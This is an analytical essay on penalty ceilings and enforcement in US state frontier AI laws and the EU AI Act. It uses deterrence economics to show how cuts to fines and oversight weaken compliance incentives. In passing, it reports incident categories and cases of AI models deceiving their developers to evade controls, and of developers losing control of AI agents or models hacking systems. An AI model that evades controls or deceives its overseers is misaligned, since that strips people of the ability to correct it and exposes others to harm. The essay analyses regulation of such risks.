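# Reduced penalties and enforcement powers in AI laws, and what they do to deterrence

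## Frontier AI laws and the calculation behind deterrence

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025, and the European Union's broader AI Act includes rules for the same companies. The state laws mainly require developers to publish a document describing how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, to follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. A developer that violates these duties faces a civil penalty, a sum that a court or agency orders it to pay to the state without a criminal conviction.

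Several of these laws passed with weaker penalties, and fewer ways to enforce them, than their earlier drafts contained. California lawmakers, for instance, lowered the highest fine in their law from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. How much such cuts matter depends on the purpose of the penalties. That purpose is usually deterrence, meaning that a company obeys because disobeying would cost it more. Economists express this comparison in a simple formula, which can be used to examine how much a cut to the fine or to the enforcer's powers changes a developer's calculation.

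### The five laws

California made the first attempt with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that passed both chambers in 2024 but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut a model down promptly, conduct safety testing, and undergo a yearly third-party audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). An early text of the bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, to which developers would report safety incidents, and allowed the attorney general to recover a civil penalty (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

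SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the narrower successor. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents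 to the state within 15 days. The law lets companies decide the content of their safety measures. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill also "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The final law imposes nearly the same requirements as SB 53 on nearly the same companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the remaining differences. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services, and lets that department write further rules. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower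 protections. The version that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 7, 2026. It copies most of the duties in the California and New York laws and adds the country's first compulsory audit. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether the developer has substantially complied, and must publish the report with redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the audit and framework requirements start on January 1, 2028. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue over a violation.

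The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. All such companies must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine dates from August 2026. The maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover, whereas the American laws cap penalties at fixed dollar amounts.

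The state laws may not last in their present form. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft bill under negotiation in the US Senate would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

### Becker's calculation

The economist Gary Becker published the standard account of deterrence in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, did without any special theory of the criminal mind. People offend when the offence has a higher expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its chance) than whatever else they could do with their time and resources. Offenders on this view have the same basic motives as everyone else, and different benefits and costs. In symbols:

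Expected utility of the offence = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is what the offence brings in, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, and U is the value the offender puts on a given sum. Becker meant f to cover every kind of punishment, so a prison term counts as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he or she puts on the lost freedom. For a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, U drops out and the expression simplifies to Y − p × f. The offence is profitable if Y is larger than p × f.

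For AI developers it helps to split f in two, because a legislature that lowers a fine ceiling touches only one part of it. The firm then complies when

G < p × (F + L)

G, the gain from violation, is what the developer saves or earns by not complying, including the value of an earlier release. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, likewise count the money a firm saves by skipping a precaution, such as pollution control equipment, as a gain. The enforcement probability p is the chance that the state finds the violation, pursues it and punishes it. All three must happen, so p is usually lower than it first looks. A state that finds half of all violations, pursues half of the ones it finds and wins 80 percent of its cases has a p of 0.2. F is the fine, which can be any amount up to the ceiling. L is everything else that enforcement costs the violator, such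 as legal fees and lost customers. The whole right-hand side is the expected sanction.

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework that outside experts will test each model before release. Skipping the tests saves $500,000 in fees and brings the release forward by a few days, which is worth another $1 million, so G is $1.5 million. Let p be 0.2, F $10 million and L zero. The expected sanction is $2 million and the firm runs the tests. Now lower F to $1 million. The expected sanction falls to $200,000 and the firm skips them. (The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic; a few days' lead may be worth far more than this to a real developer.)

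In the second case, better enforcement could not deter the firm, because even if the state punished every violation, the firm would pay $1 million and gain $1.5 million. Since p cannot exceed 1, no level of enforcement can deter a violation unless F + L is greater than G.

### When equal cuts have unequal effects

The table keeps the example's starting values, with p at 0.2 and F at $10 million, and changes only L.

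| Other losses (L) | Expected sanction at the start | After halving p | After halving F |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| $4 million | $2.8 million | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |
| $40 million | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $9.0 million |

When L is zero, the expected sanction is p times F, so halving either has the same effect, and a firm with a G of $1.5 million breaks the rule after either cut. When L is $4 million, the firm still complies if the fine is halved, but not if the probability of enforcement is halved. When L is $40 million, halving p reduces the expected sanction by half, while halving F reduces it by a tenth. The effects differ because p multiplies the firm's entire potential loss, and F is only part of that loss.

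Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same inequality to a second example, India's 2023 data protection law. A company can spend 10 crore rupees a year on compliance (a crore is ten million), or save the money and risk the statutory maximum penalty of 250 crore for failing to safeguard data, plus an assumed reputational loss of 100 crore. They set the probability at 0.15, which differs slightly from p because it combines the chance of a data breach with the chance that the regulator detects and sanctions it. The expected loss is 0.15 × 350, or 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying, and the company would comply at any probability above roughly 0.029.

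If the fine in this example were cut by 90 percent, a cut the size of California's, the expected sanction would be 0.15 × 125, or 18.75 crore, and the company would still comply. If the probability were cut by 90 percent instead, the expected sanction would be 5.25 crore, less than the 10 crore the company would save by not complying. Without the reputational loss, either cut would reduce the expected sanction to 3.75 crore, and the company would break the law.

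Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more in India than the size of the fine. This follows from their numbers, in which the maximum fine is 25 times the cost of compliance. Applying the conclusion to frontier AI without checking that ratio would be a mistake. Where the fine is smaller than the gain from a violation, even certain detection won't deter it unless L makes up the difference.

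The equivalence of p and F at zero L also depends on the firm's attitude to risk. Becker showed that an offender who dislikes risk reacts more strongly to a change in the punishment than to an equal percentage change in its probability, and that the reverse is true for one who likes risk. The studies he cites of seven American felonies mostly found that offenders reacted more strongly to probability. Those findings are a poor guide to AI companies, though. For a firm with more than $500 million in revenue, a swing of a million dollars is so small that indifference to risk seems a fair assumption.

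Raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, whereas raising p takes investigators and lawyers. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find that, with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest way to reach a given level of deterrence is the highest feasible fine and a correspondingly low probability of punishment. The case for the maximum fine weakens if offenders dislike risk. If an act does harm h, the fine that makes the offender face its full cost is h / p, so a $2 million harm with a one-in-five chance of punishment calls for a fine of $10 million. Legislatures that lower fine ceilings are giving up the cheaper means of deterrence. If L is zero, p has to rise tenfold to offset a 90 percent cut in F. An enforcer that used to punish one violation in twenty would have to punish one in two, and an enforcer that already punished one in five could not fully offset the cut even by punishing every violation.

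### What the model takes for granted

The inequality assumes that the firm knows p, considers only money, can pay the penalty, and will still exist when it is due. Later sections examine each assumption.

Becker's model needs only a rough estimate of p, not perfect knowledge or instant calculation. A developer's estimate may be very rough, however, because the oldest of the American laws is eleven months old and there is little past enforcement to base it on.

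The assumption about money has drawn the most criticism. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a paper mainly about the behaviour of AI systems, reviews two challenges to it from research on people. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine, because they treated the fine as the price of permission to be late. The legal psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people mostly obey laws because they see the authority behind them as legitimate. A frontier developer that respects the legislature may therefore comply even if the fines are trivial. But if a developer treats a $1 million ceiling as a price, it may feel freer to violate the law than if the law had named no sum. Neither finding comes from research on large corporations, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them here.

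Polinsky and Shavell note that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, so deterrence falls short whenever the right fine would be larger than that. A large frontier developer could pay a $1 million fine, but it might not be able to cover liability for a catastrophe. The survival assumption fails in similar cases, because a company that expects a disaster to ruin it anyway has little reason to fear the penalty that would follow.

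### Deterring a violation and preventing a harm

If all the assumptions hold and the expected sanction is well above G, the developer obeys the law. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what the law requires.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53 each time it commits a breach such as failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a statement that the law prohibits, or failing to follow its own framework. Causing harm is not itself a breach. A developer might promise to test carefully whether a model could help with biological weapons, say little about cyberattacks, run every test it promised, and release the model, which then breaks into a hospital's computers. If the developer's documents were accurate and complete, it would owe no penalty under the Act, however large F is.

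Polinsky and Shavell make a more general version of this point about fault-based rules, under which the state punishes a party that causes harm only if it fell below a required standard. Once the expected sanction is large enough to make everyone meet the standard, a bigger fine has no further effect, and only a stricter standard prevents more harm. Frontier AI frameworks complicate this because the company writes much of the standard itself, so a higher expected sanction gives it a reason both to keep its promises and to promise less.

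There is a serious case for letting companies write their own standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, and that disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also treats compulsory transparency as the right starting point. More detailed rules do not guarantee meaningful compliance either. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, while fines for the gravest breaches reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. The paper argues that compliance costs and heavy fines together push firms towards "avoision", in which they satisfy the letter of the law while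 escaping as much of its substance as they can.

California has already had a case of damage that its law did not cover. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack, which Wiener called a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains part of the gap. Lawmakers narrowed it during drafting, and it now covers only events that injure or kill someone, events that amount to a catastrophe, and models that deceive their developers. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs well under $1 billion can fall outside it. The California Legislature acknowledged the limits of its approach in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

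State officials now want to change the duties in SB 53. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, would have the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. They would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are still proposals, and SB 53 remains as Newsom signed it. If the legislature adopts them, a fine of the same size would apply to conduct much closer to the harm.

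## Fine ceilings compared with developer revenue

A court can fine a large frontier developer at most $1 million for a first violation of the frontier AI law in California, New York or Illinois. California keeps that limit for later violations, while New York and Illinois raise it to $3 million. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills set much higher limits, some as percentages rather than dollar amounts.

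### How the ceilings changed in drafting

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. The bill covered a newly trained model only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the ceilings for such a model started at about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also allowed claims for damages, without a cap.

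However, that penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only filed a report late would not have owed the percentage-based penalty. The sponsors added this condition in late amendments, which the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents as a response to concerns about "premature enforcement".

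New York also began with a formula. The March 2025 draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set the ceiling at 5 percent of the combined compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation. By June the sponsors had replaced these percentages with fixed sums of $10 million and, for a repeat violation, $30 million, according to the New York State Senate's later print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). This lowered the ceiling for developers whose total compute cost exceeded $200 million. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the ceiling for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million before the bill reached the governor. The March 2026 amendments then cut the fixed sums by 90 percent, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois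 adopted New York's reduced figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law and stage | First violation, up to | Later violation, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's training compute cost | 30% of the same cost |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Left blank | Left blank |
| SB 53, after committee amendments in July 2025 | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, by gravity | $10 million for the gravest |
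| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025 | 5% of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models | 15% of the same cost |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, as enacted | $1 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

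The European ceiling in the table applies to providers of general-purpose models. The Act's better-known maximum of 7 percent is for prohibited uses of AI.

California's cut is harder to describe than New York's because the $10 million figure applied to only one kind of breach. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out a scale of penalties that depended on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law and whether the breach created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. In September, lawmakers replaced the scale with a single limit.

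| Kind of breach | July 2025 ceiling | Enacted ceiling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000 | $1 million | 100 times higher |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 times higher |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million | 90 percent lower |

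The 90 percent cut applies only to developers that knowingly create a danger more than once. For everyone else, the ceiling stayed the same or rose. The July draft also gave developers 30 days to fix a first minor breach without paying a fine, but the enacted law has no such grace period. This is an odd trade if the aim is to deter catastrophes, because lawmakers lowered the maximum fine for the worst conduct and raised it for clerical mistakes.

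### The ceilings as a share of sales

The laws measure a company's size by its revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. Anthropic put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $30 billion in April 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a little over $400 billion for 2025. The table uses these rounded figures and adds a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. Each cell shows the ceiling as a share of annual revenue and how long the company needs to bring in that much revenue.

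| Annual revenue | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million | 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (threshold) | 0.2%; 17.5 hours | 0.6%; 53 hours | 2%; 7.3 days | $15 million; 11 days |
| $13 billion (OpenAI) | 0.008%; 40 minutes | 0.023%; 2 hours | 0.077%; 6.7 hours | $390 million; 11 days |
| $30 billion (Anthropic) | 0.003%; 18 minutes | 0.01%; 53 minutes | 0.033%; 2.9 hours | $900 million; 11 days |
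| $400 billion (Alphabet) | 0.00025%; 79 seconds | 0.00075%; 4 minutes | 0.0025%; 13 minutes | $12 billion; 11 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing quickly when these figures came out, so the fixed sums are probably an even smaller share of their sales by now.

A $1 million fine is 800 times as large a share of revenue for a company at the threshold as for Alphabet, but even for that company it is less than a day's sales. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer just below the threshold, with $499 million in revenue, still has reporting duties, but SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring them.

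The original ceilings were also modest compared with the European ceiling of 3 percent of turnover. California's original $10 million maximum equals 3 percent of revenue for a company with $333 million in revenue. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum was below the European one for every company with those duties. New York's original $30 million maximum, equal to 39 minutes of Alphabet's sales, exceeded 3 percent of turnover only for companies with less than $1 billion in revenue.

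None of this proves that the fines are too small to work. Becker's calculation turns on the gain from violation, and revenue is only a rough guide to that. A company can have enormous sales and save very little by publishing a document late. Revenue is most informative when the violation speeds up a release, because a few days' extra sales of a new model are probably worth more to a company that sells more. (A later section works out the break-even point.)

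### Fixed sums, training costs and turnover

The drafts set fine ceilings in three ways, which respond differently to a developer's growth. For a hypothetical developer with $13 billion in annual revenue whose latest model cost $500 million to train, the enacted California limit is $1 million, SB 1047's formula gives $50 million, and the European limit of 3 percent of turnover is $390 million. If its revenue doubles every year for three years, to $104 billion, and the cost of training a new model rises to $2 billion, the California limit is still $1 million, equal to 5 minutes of sales instead of 40. SB 1047's formula then gives $200 million, and the European limit is about $3.1 billion.

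Adjusting a fixed fine for inflation would barely slow its decline relative to revenue. At 3 percent inflation, $1 million becomes about $1.09 million after three years, while the company's sales have grown eightfold. SB 1047 indexed the dollar amounts that defined a covered model and a critical harm. But the penalties in California's and New York's enacted laws are not indexed, so those legislatures would have to pass new bills to keep the fines as heavy as they are now.

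A ceiling based on training cost can fall even though models are no safer, if developers learn to train equally capable models more cheaply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly noted in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53 that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. If our invented developer had halved its training cost to $250 million while its sales grew, SB 1047's ceiling would have dropped to $25 million. New York's first formula avoided part of the problem by adding up the cost of all the developer's frontier models, a total that can only grow. But the developer assessed and reported that cost itself, which gave it a reason to choose a low estimate.

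Turnover is easier to check than the gain from a violation, since companies already report it to investors or tax authorities, and it keeps the maximum fine at a constant share of sales. But it can be a poor match for that gain. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so a $12 billion ceiling reflects the size of that business far more than anything Google might save by skipping a safety test. For a company that has spent heavily on training and sold little, a ceiling based on turnover would be too low, so the EU sets an alternative of €15 million. This matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million, for which 3 percent would be less than €15 million.

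Before any of the state laws passed, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments keep a register of frontier models and fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for failing to comply. The fine was a backup to the main sanction, which would forbid other businesses from using an unregistered model. The developer would then lose its customers.

A fixed sum requires no calculation, and a company knows its exposure in advance. That may be enough for a law mostly about publishing documents. But if lawmakers want a penalty that will still matter to the largest developers in five years, a ceiling based on turnover, with a minimum sum, is the best of the three designs. The main objection is that the maximum is excessive for a diversified company. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the Commission must consider proportionality and the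 nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the actual fine.

American lawmakers seem to be settling on the fixed sum anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a federal proposal whose civil penalty is also $1 million per violation.

### What counts as one violation

SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million "per violation" for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the developer's own framework. The most a developer can owe is that limit multiplied by the number of violations, but the law has no rule for counting them.

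Suppose a developer's framework promises four safety tests before each release. The developer skips all four on two models, sells both models for 90 days, and publishes a report on each claiming the tests took place. A court might count the violations in several ways.

| Counting rule | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million |
| One for each model | 2 | $2 million |
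| One for each skipped test | 8 | $8 million |
| One for each skipped test and each false report | 10 | $10 million |
| One for each model on each day of sale | 180 | $180 million |

The conduct is the same in every row, but the maximum fine varies by a factor of 180 between the strictest and loosest ways of counting violations. The cut in SB 53's top ceiling changed the maximum by a factor of ten. A developer facing ten violations at $1 million each therefore faces the same maximum fine as one facing a single violation under the old $10 million limit.

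Because the clause refers to "a compliant document" and "an incident", it seems natural to count each missing document and each unreported incident as a separate violation. The two false reports would probably be two violations as well, unless the developer could show that it made the statements reasonably and in good faith. Skipped tests are harder to count, and either side could win. The clause penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a defence lawyer could argue that a company with one framework commits one violation, however many of its promises it breaks. The state would answer that each release without the promised tests is a new violation.

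Daily counting looks least likely, because legislators who want daily penalties usually specify them. SB 11, a California bill about AI replicas of people, had a penalty of up to $25,000 "for each day of violation" in the version the California State Senate (2025) passed. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it deployed an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements. Under another clause of the RAISE Act itself, a developer that operates in New York without a current disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. When a statute sets a daily penalty in one clause but not in another, a court will probably assume the difference is deliberate.

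If a developer that misses the deadline for a document faces the same $1 million maximum after one day as after three months, the ceiling does little to discourage delay. A daily penalty keeps growing, but a low rate can take a long time to matter. At $25,000 a day the total reaches $1 million after 40 days, and at $1,000 a day it takes nearly three years.

Total fines in New York and Illinois are also uncertain because the limit triples for a "subsequent" violation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) reproduces the New York clause, which doesn't define the word. If it covers any breach after the first, ten breaches in a single lawsuit could cost up to $28 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine). If it covers only breaches committed after a court has already penalised the company, the same ten could cost at most $10 million.

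SB 1047 capped total penalties for related violations at $10 million for auditors and operators of large computing clusters, evidently because its drafters saw that violations could add up. SB 53's penalty clause has no overall limit, so the attorney general could argue for a high count. California courts already count violations under the state's general consumer law, which a later section covers, and that practice may influence how they read SB 53.

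### Why the ceiling is not the expected fine

According to CalMatters' transcript, Senator Wiener told a hearing that the amended SB 53 would "establish a penalty of $1 million per violation". The enacted clause instead sets a maximum of $1 million and no minimum, and the amount depends on "the severity of the violation". New York's clause also ties the amount to severity. In the formula p × (F + L), F is therefore the fine a court is likely to award, which could be a small fraction of the maximum for a late document. If a court awarded $100,000 and the probability of enforcement were 0.2, the fine would add $20,000 to the expected sanction.

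The effect of a lower ceiling depends on how judges use it. A judge might reserve the maximum for the worst imaginable case and set other fines in proportion. Cutting the ceiling by 90 percent, to $1 million, would then cut every fine by 90 percent, and a $300,000 fine would fall to $30,000. Or a judge might first decide what the breach deserves and consult the ceiling only to check that the fine is legal. In that case the $300,000 fine would stay the same, and only fines above $1 million would fall.

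I find the second approach more plausible for breaches with an obvious price, such as a document that cost a known amount to prepare. For a skipped safety test that hurt nobody, a judge has much less to base a fine on, and the statutory maximum may be the only number available. Under both approaches, fines for the most serious violations fall the most in dollars, and developers might gain the most from those violations.

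### The case for lower ceilings

Supporters of the reduced fines make three main arguments, the oldest of which is that larger fines would be disproportionate. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to the $1 million limit, in a letter that the committee reprinted in September 2025. They called it excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty. They have a point about the paperwork, because SB 53 requires a good deal of it and a company can miss a 15-day reporting deadline while it is still working out what happened.

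But the July draft had already addressed this with a $10,000 limit for minor mistakes and a grace period for a first one. Lawmakers could have kept those protections along with the $10 million limit for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. Proportionality is a good argument for a graduated scale, but California's amendments removed that scale when they lowered the maximum.

Another argument is that developers benefit from uniform rules. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Hochul described New York's law as part of "a unified benchmark" with California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the similarity. Davis Wright Tremaine goes further and calls the three state laws a de facto national standard. Uniform duties save money because a company can write one framework for every state, but it is much less clear what uniform fines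 save. A developer prepares the same document whether the penalty for omitting it is $1 million or $10 million, and people still call the laws harmonised even though New York has a higher limit for repeat violations.

Uniformity also partly offsets the penalty cuts, because one omission can break three laws when three states impose the same duty. Once all three frameworks are compulsory in 2028, a developer that ignores a promise it made in each of them could owe up to $3 million for a first violation, or $7 million for a later one. That assumes all three attorneys general sue, which is far from certain.

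The argument that smaller fines helped these bills become law is harder to answer. A law with a small fine deters more than a vetoed bill with a large one, and the veto of SB 1047 shows that this was a real possibility. In New York, Andrews attributes the weaker final text to pressure from the technology industry, and Hochul took nearly all the time she had before signing. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors wrote of "ferocious opposition" from lobbyists and investors. They also presented the $3 million fine for repeat violations as an increase. It is higher than California's fine, but a tenth of what they had got through the legislature six months earlier.

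Nobody can show that the size of the fine decided the outcome. The California committee listed about a dozen concessions in SB 53, including the loss of independent audits and narrower definitions of an incident, and the trade groups still refused to support the bill. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and ignored how people used them. He did not object to the penalties, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". I suspect that, at least in California, the package of concessions mattered a great deal and the lower ceiling on its own mattered little. In New York, the fines were among the few provisions with a number attached, which made them easy to bargain over, and the lower figures may have been one of the conditions for the governor's signature.

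## The chance that a violation is found and punished

The size of a fine matters little to a developer that does not expect to pay it. A developer pays only if its conduct counts as a violation, someone outside the company learns of it, the enforcer opens a case, the case succeeds, and the law is still in force when the court rules. The enforcement probability p is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each conditional on the earlier steps. Lawmakers can therefore lower p a lot without changing the penalty clause.

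The invented figures below compare a law that has broad definitions and compulsory audits with a narrower law that has neither.

| Step | Broad law | Running product | Narrow law | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct counts as a violation | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Someone outside learns of it | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| The enforcer opens a case | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
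| The case succeeds | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| The law is still in force | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Although every chance in the narrow law is at least one half, a violator still escapes about nine times out of ten. For a $1 million fine and no other losses, the expected sanction falls from about $230,000 to $98,000. If the maximum fine has also dropped from $10 million to $1 million, as it did in California for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations, the expected sanction falls from $2.3 million to $98,000, or 96 percent.

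A single p for a whole law is a simplification, because some breaches are much easier to see than others. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its framework, but a skipped internal test may leave no public trace. Suppose the five chances are 0.95, 1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 for an unpublished framework, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for a skipped test. Then p is about 0.34 for the framework and 0.03 for the test. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by p, the fine for the skipped test should be about ten times as large if both breaches do the same harm, but SB 53 sets the same maximum fine for both.

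### What still counts as a violation

Between July and September 2025, lawmakers narrowed SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. The text on the left below comes from the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and the text on the right matches the enacted law.

| Event | Reportable in the July 2025 draft | Reportable as enacted |
|---|---|---|
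| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this | Always | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
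| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | Always | Always |

The change to the first row seems the hardest to defend. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of a frontier model, and the developer would owe California no incident report until somebody got hurt. By then the thieves could have stripped out the model's safeguards. (Lawmakers did widen one definition. A catastrophe now means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where the July draft required more than 100.)

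The narrower wording may leave out many events. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably did not require a report unless an episode injured someone or met the deception test. OpenAI had opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company now wanted it strengthened. The November study that Ziosi co-wrote also concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

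Each narrowing of the events that developers must report lowers the chance that a violation is found and punished in two ways. A developer that stays silent about an excluded event breaks no reporting rule, and the state loses a lead that might have exposed another violation, such as failing to run a test that the developer's framework promised.

A second amendment narrowed the July draft's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The enacted law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake about a poorly understood technology, but it makes cases harder to win. The dispute shifts from whether a statement was false to what the company's staff knew when they wrote it, and most evidence of that is in the company's own files. The exemption covers only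 statements, so a developer that departs from its framework in good faith has still broken the law.

Developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can reduce the chance that their conduct counts as a violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay linked to the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher describes how Anthropic prepared for SB 53. The company already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before the law took effect it published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the statute. By Gallagher's account, this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If a framework doesn't require a safeguard, leaving it out doesn't violate the framework, however closely the state monitors the company.

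### How anyone would find out

SB 53 gives the state no routine way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows that lawmakers also added a step before incident reports reach the enforcer. The July draft would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general, who brings the cases. Developers now report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward reports but does not have to. The office must review developers' reports but can ignore reports from the public. The July draft would also have required developers to publish their assessments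 of the risks from models they use internally. They now send the office a confidential summary, which is exempt from the state's public records law.

These documents are secret because criminals or foreign adversaries could exploit a detailed account of a model's weaknesses, a real danger that trade groups warned about. But outside groups have found the alleged violations so far by reading published documents, and they don't have access to the secret ones.

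By September, lawmakers had also removed mandatory audits. The committee's July amendments would have required a yearly third-party check of each developer's compliance with its own protocol, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to grow.

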